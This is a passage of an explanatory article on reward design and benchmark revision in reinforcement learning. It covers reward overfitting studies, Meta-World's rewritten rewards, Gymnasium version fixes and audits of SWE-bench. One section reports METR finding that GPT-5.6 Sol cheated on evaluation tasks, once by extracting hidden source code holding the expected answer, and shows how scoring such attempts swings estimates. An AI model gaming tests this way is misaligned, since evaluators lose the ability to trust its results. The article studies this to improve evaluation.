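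Training neural networks takes longer, so they compared the algorithms on only 107 reward functions, all written by participants in a study described below. The algorithms were Q-learning and three that use neural networks (PPO, A2C and DDQN).

| Settings compared | Reward functions | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factors 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factors 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
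| Discount factors 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rates 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |

Knowing which rewards work well in one setting is therefore almost no help in predicting which work well in another, even when the algorithms are related. DDQN is derived from Q-learning, but the reward rankings for the two are unrelated.

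Some of this disagreement between rankings must be noise, because ten runs give only a rough average. Booth and colleagues picked one reward function for further testing because its scores were so far apart, at 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. In 30 further runs the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, so the difference is real, but it shrank by nearly half. They do not report how well two rankings from the *same* setting agree, so it is unclear how much higher the correlations could have been. Their follow-up tests on Q-learning are stronger evidence, because they retrained selected reward functions 1,000 times each and still found large differences between settings.

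They also checked whether the best reward for one setting beat the top three from another, and it did in 16 of 18 comparisons. Both exceptions involve the same reward function, which gives 0.5 for every fed step and subtracts 0.05 for every hungry one. It had come first at a discount factor of 0.99, and it did at least as well at 0.8 and 0.5 as the rewards that had come first there. Since every episode lasts 200 steps, this reward summed over an episode is the performance metric, rescaled and shifted. The plain metric also came first among the 107 reward functions for PPO and A2C. At the higher learning rate, however, another reward gave Q-learning about 38 fed steps per episode, compared with 27 for the metric. A designer should still try the plain metric as the reward before tuning one.

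### How an overfitted reward spoils an ablation study

In an *ablation study*, researchers remove one component of a method and, if the results get worse, conclude that the component was helping. Booth and colleagues point out that if somebody tuned the reward with the component in place, the results may get worse only because the reward no longer suits the method.

Their own figures can illustrate this. Suppose a researcher claims that a method works because it plans far ahead, and tests the claim with an ablation that cuts the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.5. The table gives the average number of fed steps per episode over 1,000 runs.

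| Reward per step | Discount factor 0.99 | Discount factor 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry: −0.05 if thirsty, −0.1 if not. Fed: 1 if thirsty, 0.5 if not | 49.6 | 5.0 |
| Hungry: −0.5. Fed: −0.1 if thirsty, −0.05 if not | 4.3 | 48.1 |
| Hungry: −0.05. Fed: 0.5 | 49.0 | 50.3 |

Planning ahead looks ten times better with the first reward and disastrous with the second, and it makes no clear difference with the third. A paper that reported only the first result would look convincing. Booth and colleagues chose the first two rewards for their extreme gaps, so the choice of reward would distort an ordinary ablation study less.

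The failure in the first row probably occurs because a hungry agent loses 0.1 per step if it has drunk but only 0.05 if it hasn't. At a discount factor of 0.5, food five or more steps away is worth almost nothing, so a thirsty agent does better to stay thirsty and never eats. An agent with a long horizon drinks despite the small loss. The designer would not have noticed this, because every pilot run at 0.99 went well. The failure in the second row is harder to explain.

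A fairer ablation study would score the full and reduced versions of the method on a reward tuned for neither, or give the reduced version as much tuning as the full one had.

### What practitioners do

Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners who had designed a reward function in the past year, and 22 had used trial and error on their most recent one. In driving, all eight groups that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had also used trial and error.

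The survey also asked how people judged their rewards. Eighteen watched a trained agent, 15 plotted a performance metric, and only 2 scored example trajectories, the one method on the list that needs no training. In response to disappointing behaviour, 7 had changed the reward to close a loophole and 13 had changed it to help the agent past a plateau. Respondents could choose several answers, but the second kind of change was clearly common, and it is the most likely to produce overfitting.

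In a separate study, 30 participants had an hour to train the best agent they could in Hungry-Thirsty, choosing the reward, the algorithm and its settings. Booth and colleagues call them experts, though they included 17 doctoral students, 7 advanced undergraduates and 1 postdoctoral researcher. They tried 4.1 reward functions on average, and 97 per cent of them added shaping, although every algorithm on offer could learn from the plain metric.

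Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct at least in the easiest layouts, 15 (68 per cent) overfitted their reward. Booth and colleagues retrained on all of each participant's rewards with DDQN, PPO and A2C, regardless of which algorithm the participant had used. They counted the final choice as overfitted if an earlier reward beat it by 20,000 points, or 4 fed steps per episode, with any one of the three algorithms.

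That test is lenient. Each participant has several chances to fail it. It also counts people who simply chose badly, because it doesn't check, as the formal definition requires, that the final reward was better with the participant's own algorithm. And 20,000 points is small compared with the drop of about 93,000 in the DDQN average when Booth and colleagues repeated the runs. When they instead averaged over the three algorithms, the figure was 46 per cent (11 of 24). This lower figure is probably the better guide, and it's still high for a task with only four numbers to set.

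In the hardest layouts, with food and water in opposite corners, 53 per cent of participants submitted a reward whose best policy was not the intended one. In the easiest, with food and water in adjacent corners, 17 per cent did. Participants were asked to write a reward that worked in every layout, so 53 per cent is the right figure to quote, but many of these rewards did work in some layouts.

### Judging each step instead of the sum

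Booth and colleagues recorded what participants said as they worked, and found that 83 per cent ranked the four conditions by how good each was to be in and assigned rewards to match. In such a ranking, being fed and not thirsty gets 1, being hungry and thirsty gets −1, and the other two conditions get values in between. But the learner maximises the sum of rewards over an episode, so a mildly good condition that can last indefinitely may add up to more than an excellent one that is hard to reach.

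One participant paid 1 for fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for hungry and not thirsty, −0.35 for fed and thirsty, and −1 for both hungry and thirsty. On the smaller grid, food can be nine steps from the water. Consider a lucky trip, on which the agent does not get thirsty before it reaches the food:

- nine steps out, hungry but not thirsty: 9 × 0.3 = 2.7;
- about ten steps of eating until thirst returns: 10;
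- nine steps back, hungry and thirsty: −9.

The lucky trip earns a total of 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns more without ever eating, at 0.3 per step, or 0.17 if it is thirsty one step in ten. Most trips earn less than the lucky one because the chance of getting thirsty on the way out is 61 per cent.

Only 30 per cent of participants mentioned that rewards add up. One who did warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty could keep the agent at the water, but still submitted a function that gave 0.5 for that state and failed in the hardest layouts. The corridor's first draft has the same fault because it gives a small reward for every visit to the charging pad. Writing out two or three whole trajectories and adding up their rewards would have revealed both faults.

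### Where trial and error is acceptable

Knox and colleagues accept trial and error for two purposes. A designer may use it to tune a separate shaping reward, which doesn't change the problem. A designer may also correct the true reward if watching a policy has changed their understanding of what the task should measure, provided the correction only makes the reward match that new understanding.

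Some reward changes are easy to classify. Temporarily lowering the crash penalty to get a car moving belongs in the shaping reward, because the designer still thinks crashes matter just as much. If a robot earns points by flipping a block over, "height of the bottom face" was a poor description of stacking, and the designer may rewrite it.

*FastTD3* (2025), which introduces a learning algorithm of the same name for simulated humanoid robots, reports that a walking reward tuned for PPO gave a natural gait with PPO but made the robot jerk its arms with FastTD3. With stronger penalties in the reward, the robot walked more smoothly under FastTD3. But PPO learned slowly on the new reward, and the resulting walk was too slow to be useful. The paper suggests that different algorithms may need different rewards.

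Alternatively, jerky arm movements may always have earned a higher return under the original reward, and PPO may never have learned that behaviour. In that case, the added penalties correct a real flaw and belong in the true reward, and PPO's slow walk is a failure of learning. Scoring the first two gaits under the original reward would help distinguish the two explanations. If the jerky gait has the higher return, the reward was wrong. If the natural gait does, FastTD3 failed to find the better behaviour, and the extra penalties are shaping.

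Before changing the true reward, the designer should be able to produce two trajectories that the current version ranks in the wrong order and explain the error without mentioning any learner. This test works for most disputed changes. For example, the designer can justify a change by showing that the reward function gives more reward for waiting beside the goal than for reaching it. If PPO gets stuck, that is a reason to look for such an error, but it doesn't justify a change by itself.

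A designer may notice a flaw only because the favoured method failed. The two trajectories prove that the flaw is genuine, so the designer should fix it, but investigating only the favoured method's failures can bias the task. Suppose a draft has ten genuine flaws, five that hold back the favoured method and five that hold back its rival. A designer who investigates only the favoured method's failures may fix the first five and never see the others. The resulting task would be unfair even though every correction was right. After fixing the flaw, the designer should therefore examine the rival's failures and the favoured method's successes just as closely.

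Changes to difficulty don't fit either of the two permitted purposes. If the corridor is 40 cells long and no learner reaches the end, the designer may reasonably shorten it, even though the aim hasn't changed. This creates a different task, which is fine before the freeze, but the choice of length affects how the methods compare. A corridor short enough for random exploration to succeed will hide the advantage of a method that explores better. The designer can keep several lengths instead of picking one.

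A similar problem arises when a designer keeps only the tasks that a particular language model solves some of the time. This is harmless if every method in the comparison starts from that model. If some start from another model, the selection favours the methods that start from the one used to choose the tasks.

### Safeguards and the evidence for them

The best-tested safeguard is to repeat the important results on fresh seeds and fresh tasks after the freeze. For the DDQN result, repeating the runs with fresh seeds removed nearly half of an apparent gap. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, researchers developed a reward-writing method by trying 24 configurations on four robot-arm tasks, then ranked it against other methods on 21 tasks. The ranking held without those four tasks, and also without any of the seven used at any point in development. This check was worthwhile because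 most of the 30 design choices they tested showed no clear benefit across tasks and methods.

Fresh instances are just as important for checking the reward itself. In the study of 30 participants, each new training run drew a new layout, and a third of the layouts put food and water in opposite corners. Most of the submitted rewards failed in those layouts, but someone who trained only the required three agents had a 30 per cent chance of never seeing one. New seeds and layouts correct only for luck and narrow testing, however, because a reward that suits one algorithm better will do so on every seed.

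Piloting the task with several different kinds of learner addresses that problem more directly. In *Learning Realistic Athletic Sprinting Without Demonstrations* (2026), simulated runners trained on the same objective covered around 100 metres in 10 seconds with TD3 and SAC, but around 60 with PPO. A designer who had piloted the task with PPO alone might have taken 60 metres for the limit. However, the researchers used a version of TD3 by default, so anyone using these figures to compare algorithms would need to know whether the researchers had shaped the objective while watching how that version performed.

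This evidence shows that one learner is not enough, but not that three or four are. The near-zero correlations between algorithms suggest that a reward can suit every pilot learner and still suit the next one badly, so the safeguard of using several remains a reasoned proposal. It would be stronger if the learners used to adjust the reward took no part in the comparison. Designers can still follow the advice to search for exploits with the most capable learner available, even if that is the method they favour, provided they never treat its failures as a reason to make the task easier.

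Keeping the performance metric separate from the reward makes overfitting visible but doesn't prevent it. The Hungry-Thirsty experiments depended on this separation, and many participants overfitted even though they saw the true metric plotted for every training episode. Knox and colleagues also want researchers to report the return. Of the eight closely studied driving papers that used reward shaping, only three did. In most of the eight, readers could not tell whether frequent collisions came from poor learning or from a reward that tolerated them.

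Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once as part of the problem and once as a setting of the algorithm, though they do not test this proposal. In a comparison, researchers could tune a separate training reward for each method, then score all the methods on the problem's reward, which stays fixed. This is probably the cleanest arrangement, but it is fair only if every method gets the same number of tuning attempts, and it multiplies the number of training runs.

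Writing a stopping rule in advance is also a proposal, but simple arithmetic supports it. Suppose two methods are equally good overall and each draft of the reward is equally likely to favour either one, independently of the other drafts. A designer who tries up to four drafts and stops at the first one on which their preferred method leads will end with that method ahead 94 per cent of the time. A better rule does not depend on which method is ahead. For example, the designer might freeze the task when the reference solution works, the ranking checks pass, and at least two of the four pilot learners solve it on half their seeds, and abandon it if six drafts fail to meet these conditions. The rule should also fix the length of the pilot runs, preferably at the length the comparison will use.

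The last safeguard is a record of rejected drafts, with the reason for each change and the learner that prompted it. The design reports that Gilbert and colleagues propose are similar, since they would list the metrics the designers considered, but they are a policy proposal and are not presented as a way to prevent overfitting. Booth and colleagues could detect overfitting among their participants only because they had every reward each person had tried. Other researchers could use a record of drafts to check for overfitting by rerunning the finished comparison on two or three rejected drafts that also pass the ranking checks. If a different method wins, the original result depended on the choice of draft, and the paper should report this beside the score.

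## When a frozen task may be revised

Validation can miss a fault that researchers discover only after comparing several methods on the frozen task. They must then either keep the faulty task or change it, even though it was meant to stay fixed.

### The arguments for and against a change

The argument against a change has three premises:

1. Scores can show which method is better only if every method faced the same task.
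2. A revised task is a different task, so the old scores no longer count. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that changes to an established environment need justifying for this reason, since the older results are one of the main reasons to use it.
3. Anyone who changes a task after seeing the results can favour a method, even by accident.

In the corridor, changing the time limit can change which method wins. Suppose method A reaches the goal in 12 moves on half its seeds and stays still on the rest, while method B always reaches the goal but takes 30 moves. With the corrected reward and a limit of 60 steps, A averages 4.4 and B averages 7. If someone cuts the limit to 25 steps and B behaves as before, B runs out of time and scores −2.5, so A wins. The reference solution works and the designer's four strategies stay in order under both limits, so neither check is a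 reason to prefer one limit.

Actual changes to a task can also suit one kind of learner. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* describes how OpenAI's Gym library cut episodes off at 200 steps in an environment that had been standard for over 20 years, to improve the performance of neural-network learners.

The argument for revising the task is that researchers compare methods to find out which is better at something, such as walking or repairing software. If the task rewards something else, the comparison shows which method is better at that instead, and testing more methods doesn't fix the problem.

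These arguments are easier to reconcile than they look. The first two premises rule out comparing an old score with a new one, but they don't stop researchers from running every method again. The third is harder to deal with, because nobody can forget results they have seen. Researchers can, however, limit how much choice they have in making the change, and let readers see its effect. This suggests five conditions:

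- **Researchers can show the defect without mentioning which method wins.** This is an inference. It extends the test for changes before the freeze, which asks for two trajectories that the reward ranks in the wrong order.
- **The change is the smallest one that repairs the defect.** This is also an inference. Every extra change is another chance to favour a method, and makes it harder to tell why the scores moved.
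- **Every method in the comparison runs again on the new version.** *Meta-World+* recommends that researchers run their own baselines instead of copying published numbers.
- **Researchers report results on both versions.** The sources only go as far as keeping old versions available, so this too is partly an inference.
- **The new version has its own name.** *OpenAI Gym* made this a rule, and Towers and colleagues describe it as the convention in Gymnasium.

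It's best to write down the conditions for revising a task when it is frozen, before anyone has a result to defend. Similarly, the reports that Gilbert and colleagues propose for deployed systems would state when the report itself needs updating.

Researchers can check that a revision changed only what it was meant to by replaying the same actions in both versions and comparing the trajectories. *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (2026) compares eleven environments across releases of Gym and Gymnasium. It installs each release separately and records the version of NumPy, a numerical library, so that a change in NumPy isn't mistaken for a change in the dynamics. Small rounding differences can still grow until two trajectories look unrelated. The paper's remedy is to compare fewer steps, because accepting larger differences could hide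 a real change.

### Meta-World's two rewards under one name

The revision of Meta-World, a suite of 50 robot-arm tasks, met almost none of these conditions. The suite's original rewards, now called V1, were adapted from a single task's reward function. For some tasks, optimising these rewards would never produce a policy with a high success rate, which was a good reason to revise them.

The developers later overwrote V1 with a new set, V2. In the pick-and-place task, the reward for a step had reached about 1,200 under V1 but reaches 10 under V2. Some researchers noticed the change. *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (2021) attributes the difference between its baseline scores and the original ones to the rewritten rewards, and links the rewrite to a public discussion of faults in V1. But "v2" was only an informal name, and later papers compared scores from the two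 versions as if they came from the same task.

*Meta-World+* reran three methods under each reward function. The table shows their success rates (%) on ten tasks, alongside a comparison published in 2024.

| Method | Published comparison | All on V1 | All on V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.8 (V1) | 71.4 | 84.9 |
| PaCo | 85.4 (V2) | 26.2 | 73.6 |
| MOORE | 88.7 (V2) | 61.4 | 83.2 |

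Soft Modularization came last in the published comparison but comes first when all three methods use the same reward, whichever reward that is. The mismatch in rewards explains most, but not all, of this reversal. MOORE's published lead over Soft Modularization was 16.9 points. Moving Soft Modularization to V2 removes 13.1 of them, which would leave MOORE slightly ahead. MOORE falls behind only because it also scored 5.5 points lower in the rerun than in the published comparison. Soft Modularization's resulting lead of 1.7 points is small for a comparison with ten seeds per method. On the full set of 50 tasks, *Meta-World+* gives two figures for MOORE under V2, 65.3 and 72.0. Soft Modularization's 65.8 lies between them, so the order is unclear.

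V2 also went well beyond fixing faults. Its designers wanted similar reward scales across tasks, because large differences in scale had been a major difficulty for learners that train on many tasks at once. They deliberately made that difficulty less important, which changed what the benchmark measured. They also added terms to a task's reward until PPO learned the task well enough. PPO eventually reached a success rate of about 90 per cent on at least 45 of the 50 tasks, but a reward shaped around one learner can suit others less well.

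*Meta-World+* could not reproduce one older result, even with the V1 rewards. PCGrad, another method for learning many tasks, had a published success rate of 90 per cent on the ten tasks but reached 70.5 per cent in the rerun. This is probably because the original experiments used an early version of Meta-World that is no longer available. *Meta-World+* now offers the V1 and V2 rewards as named options and deliberately adds no third.

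### Numbered repairs in Gymnasium

Gymnasium's simulated robots, which run in the MuJoCo physics simulator, have gone from version 0 to version 5 since 2016. *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, an announcement from the Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, estimates that hundreds if not thousands of papers have used the robots.

Version 5 fixed errors in the reward. Hopper, the one-legged robot, earns a bonus of 1 for each step on which it is healthy, meaning roughly that it hasn't fallen over. According to the Farama Foundation's *Hopper* page, earlier code paid the bonus even when the robot was unhealthy. An episode normally ends as soon as the robot becomes unhealthy, so the error adds at most one bonus per episode. Even so, the announcement reports faster learning after the fix. Humanoid, a two-legged robot, had a different error in version 4. Its penalty for large contact forces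 was always zero, according to the Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* page.

A researcher can easily demonstrate both defects without training anything, by running one episode in which the robot falls and printing each term of the reward.

The developers gave the repaired environments a new version number and kept several old versions. The Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo* page lists version 4 as maintained for reproducibility and versions 2 and 3 as available in a separate package. Versions 0 and 1 are no longer in the library. Old versions can stop working when the software they depend on changes. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes* report that in Pusher, where an arm pushes a block, the model made the block lighter than air, which caused problems under newer releases of the simulator. The developers disabled version 4 for those releases and corrected the block in version 5.

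Version 5 is a weaker example of making the smallest change. It combined the reward repairs with different observations, a requirement for a newer release of the simulator, and a correction to a robot whose right foot had less than half the friction of its left. If a method's score on Humanoid changes between versions 4 and 5, a researcher can't tell from the two scores which change was responsible. The developers had a practical reason to combine the changes, since a separate version for each would leave users with a dozen versions of Humanoid. They also made some of the changes adjustable, so a researcher can, for example, set the weight of the contact penalty to zero and measure how much that repair matters.

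Version numbers help only if developers update them every time the environment changes. According to the Humanoid page, the robot's body changed slightly in Gym 0.21 but the environment kept its old version number, so results from before and after are not comparable. *Minari* (2026), which introduces a library for sharing reinforcement-learning datasets, warns that a different simulator release or time limit is enough to cause the same problem. The library stores the environment's specification with the data and can check the installed software against a list of required packages. A frozen task needs a similar record, because a name such as "Humanoid-v4" does not specify the simulator release.

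### Two audits of SWE-bench

SWE-bench measures whether language models can repair real software. Each problem comes from an issue reported and fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the unrepaired code, and hidden tests act as the verifier. Some of these tests fail before the repair and must pass after it, and the others must pass both before and after.

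OpenAI helped revise SWE-bench in 2024 by excluding faulty problems. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and the 500 that remained became SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that many faults had survived the review. The company stopped publishing scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Later that year, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported faults in SWE-bench Pro as well, and the company withdrew its recommendation.

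| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro, public tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks chosen for close review | 138 that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs | 286 that an automated filter flagged |
| Engineers per reviewed task | At least 6 | 5 |
| Faulty tasks found | About 82 (59.4% of those reviewed) | 200 by AI agents with a researcher's final judgement; 249 by engineers |
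| Share of the whole set | At least 16% | 27.4% or 34.1% |

The figure of 59.4 per cent applies only to Verified tasks that a strong model often failed, where faulty tests are most likely, and not to all Verified tasks. The audit was also much better suited to finding tests that reject correct work than tests that accept incorrect work. If a lenient test passes bad repairs, o3 probably "solved" the task consistently, so nobody reviewed it. The Pro audit looked for both kinds of fault. For 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, engineers chose lenient tests more often than any other problem.

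One fault in Verified can be confirmed from the task alone. The hidden tests for a problem in Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import the function `get_annotation`. The problem description never mentions this name, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. The engineers who reviewed Pro similarly judged the description, the tests and the reference solution before looking at the models' attempts. This nearly meets the first condition, although the automated filter had already used those attempts to choose the tasks.

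OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so it has an interest in which tasks count. Outsiders can check part of its judgement from published examples like the Pylint one, but they have to rely on the reviewers for the rest.

Verified's second problem was memorization, which better tests could not have fixed. The projects are public, and every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce a reference solution or details of the description for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from a later release. On a 500-task benchmark, 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points. The best published score had risen by 6 points in the previous six months, so memorization could raise a score by about as much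 as six months of progress did.

### An exploit that only one method finds

Suppose researchers froze the corridor task with the shaping mistake that lets a robot stop at cell 11 and keep its reward. A robot trained with method A learns to do this and scores 9.9, while one trained with method B walks to the goal and scores 8.8. Fixing the mistake would remove A's lead, which looks like the kind of interference a freeze should prevent.

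The revision is still justified, because the reward would rank these two trajectories in the wrong order even if neither method existed. The smallest repair is to set the potential to zero when time runs out. Both methods then run again, and the original scores stay in the paper, where A's 9.9 is still evidence that A is good at maximising reward.

Some exploits need only a small repair. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on how the research organisation Epoch AI runs the benchmark of that name, describes removing the part of each project's history that comes after the original issue, because a model could look up the human solution there. Epoch AI also keeps a dated log of changes to its set-up.

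Until the repaired version is ready, researchers have to decide how to score runs in which a method used the exploit. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, faced this decision in June when it was measuring the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a human would take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. Using its standard set-up for running models, METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

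| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The largest estimate is about 24 times the smallest, although all three come from the same runs. Each treatment has a drawback. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure can underestimate a model's ability, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting these attempts as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

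METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure. METR reported the estimate under this rule first, also published the other two, and said it did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. Without a standing rule, a researcher could have chosen the 11-hour or the 270-hour estimate depending on how capable they wanted the model to look, and defended either choice.

The rule can also determine which of two methods ranks higher. Suppose each method attempts 100 tasks. Method A solves 50 legitimately and fails 50. Method B solves 40 legitimately, exploits a flaw in 30 and fails 30.

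| Treatment of exploits | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 50% | 40% |
| Discard | 50% | 57% |
| Count as successes | 50% | 70% |

Before the first result, researchers should decide what counts as an exploit, who judges unclear cases and how to score them. METR's definition covers exploiting bugs in the environment and using strategies that the task disallows. Which strategies are disallowed depends on the instructions, so they need to be final as well. METR notes that the instructions' exact wording can affect how often a model cheats.

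### Tasks that no method solves, or that every method solves

When every method fails a task, researchers have reason to inspect it, but the failures alone don't justify changing it. The Verified audit examined 138 tasks, all of which a strong model often failed. Reviewers found serious faults in about 82 of them and none in the other 56, which may just have been hard. Removing all 138 would have made the benchmark easier by deleting many difficult questions that were probably sound.

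If the reference solution fails, or the verifier rejects work that is clearly correct, a repair meets the first condition. If the task is sound but the learners can't do it, an easier version may still be worth having, but it is a new task, and the original should remain for learners that improve.

A task that every method solves may still be sound. By the time the Farama Foundation released version 5 of its MuJoCo environments, two standard algorithms, TD3 and SAC, could solve even the most complex of them. Making a robot heavier or raising its target speed would separate the methods' scores again, but the choice of change would affect which method scored highest. The developers kept the existing robots and made it possible to load other models, including realistic ones. Researchers can still use the old tasks to compare how quickly methods learn.

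Before calling a frozen task too easy, researchers should check that the methods solve it in the intended way. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, some policies won battles without observing them. This exposed a defect in the benchmark, and the repaired version was released under a new name, SMACv2.

### A bug on which years of results rest

Ant, a four-legged robot in Gymnasium and its predecessor, observes the forces on its body. A bug report, pratikac's *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3*, noted that these forces were all zero even though the robot was standing on the ground. They made up 84 of the 111 numbers it observed. The fault appeared with version 2.0 of the simulator and also affected Humanoid. It changed the rewards too, because both robots are penalized for large contact forces. JamesKCS's *Contact forces are still zero in Ant-v2* (2022) reported the problem again in February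 of that year.

Users commenting on the first report discussed whether papers that used the faulty set-up could still be trusted. One said that comparisons between methods on the same simulator version were as valid as any others, but that comparisons across versions were pointless. Another worried that one algorithm might beat a second under the old simulator and lose to it under the new one.

Both had a point. A paper that ran every method with the contact readings at zero shows which did best on that task, but not which would do best if the robot could sense contact with the ground. Even a good method designed to use contact information would gain nothing from it in the faulty version.

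The condition that every method be rerun can apply only to new comparisons, because nobody is going to repeat hundreds of older papers. Researchers can choose a few influential methods that ranked differently in the old results and run them on both versions. If the order stays the same, the older conclusions probably hold, and if it changes, readers know which claims to doubt. Either way, the faulty version has to remain available unchanged. Quietly repairing it would leave the old scores attached to a task that no longer exists, as happened with Meta-World.

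### Alternatives to a revision

When a benchmark is made of many separate tasks, excluding the faulty ones is the alternative that takes the least work. If researchers saved the score for each task, they can recalculate the totals without running anything again. Excluding tasks works less well for learners that trained on the faulty ones, because the faults may have affected what they learned. It doesn't work at all for a single task such as Hopper, which has no separate parts to remove.

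Choosing which tasks to inspect can also bias the result. Suppose models X and Y each solve 350 of 500 tasks, and reviewers inspect only the tasks that X failed. They exclude 80 as faulty, 30 of which Y had solved. X now has 350 out of 420, or 83 per cent, and Y has 320, or 76 per cent. The 80 tasks may all be faulty, but the reviewers did not look for similar faults among the tasks that only Y failed. They should inspect both models' failures and a random sample of the tasks that both passed.

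Adding a second metric leaves the frozen task and every old score in place. In the corridor with the shaping mistake, recording whether the robot reaches the goal shows that method A's score of 9.9 doesn't reflect success. But A trained on a reward that favoured waiting, and the new metric can't show what it would have learned from a correct reward. A second metric is therefore enough when the reward is acceptable for training but omits something the final score should measure. When the reward encourages the wrong behaviour, researchers have to retrain the methods. Meta-World always measured success separately from reward, but replacing the reward raised one method's success rate from 26 to 74 per cent.

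Withdrawing a task makes sense when no repair can restore what it measured. Even if OpenAI had corrected every test in SWE-bench Verified, the models would still have remembered solutions. But after a withdrawal, new results can no longer be compared directly with earlier ones, and there is pressure to adopt a replacement quickly. SWE-bench Pro has a larger known share of faulty tasks than SWE-bench Verified, which it was meant to replace, although the two audits used such different search methods that the real difference is uncertain. Researchers who withdraw a task need to validate its successor before they recommend it, starting with the reference solution and the verifier.
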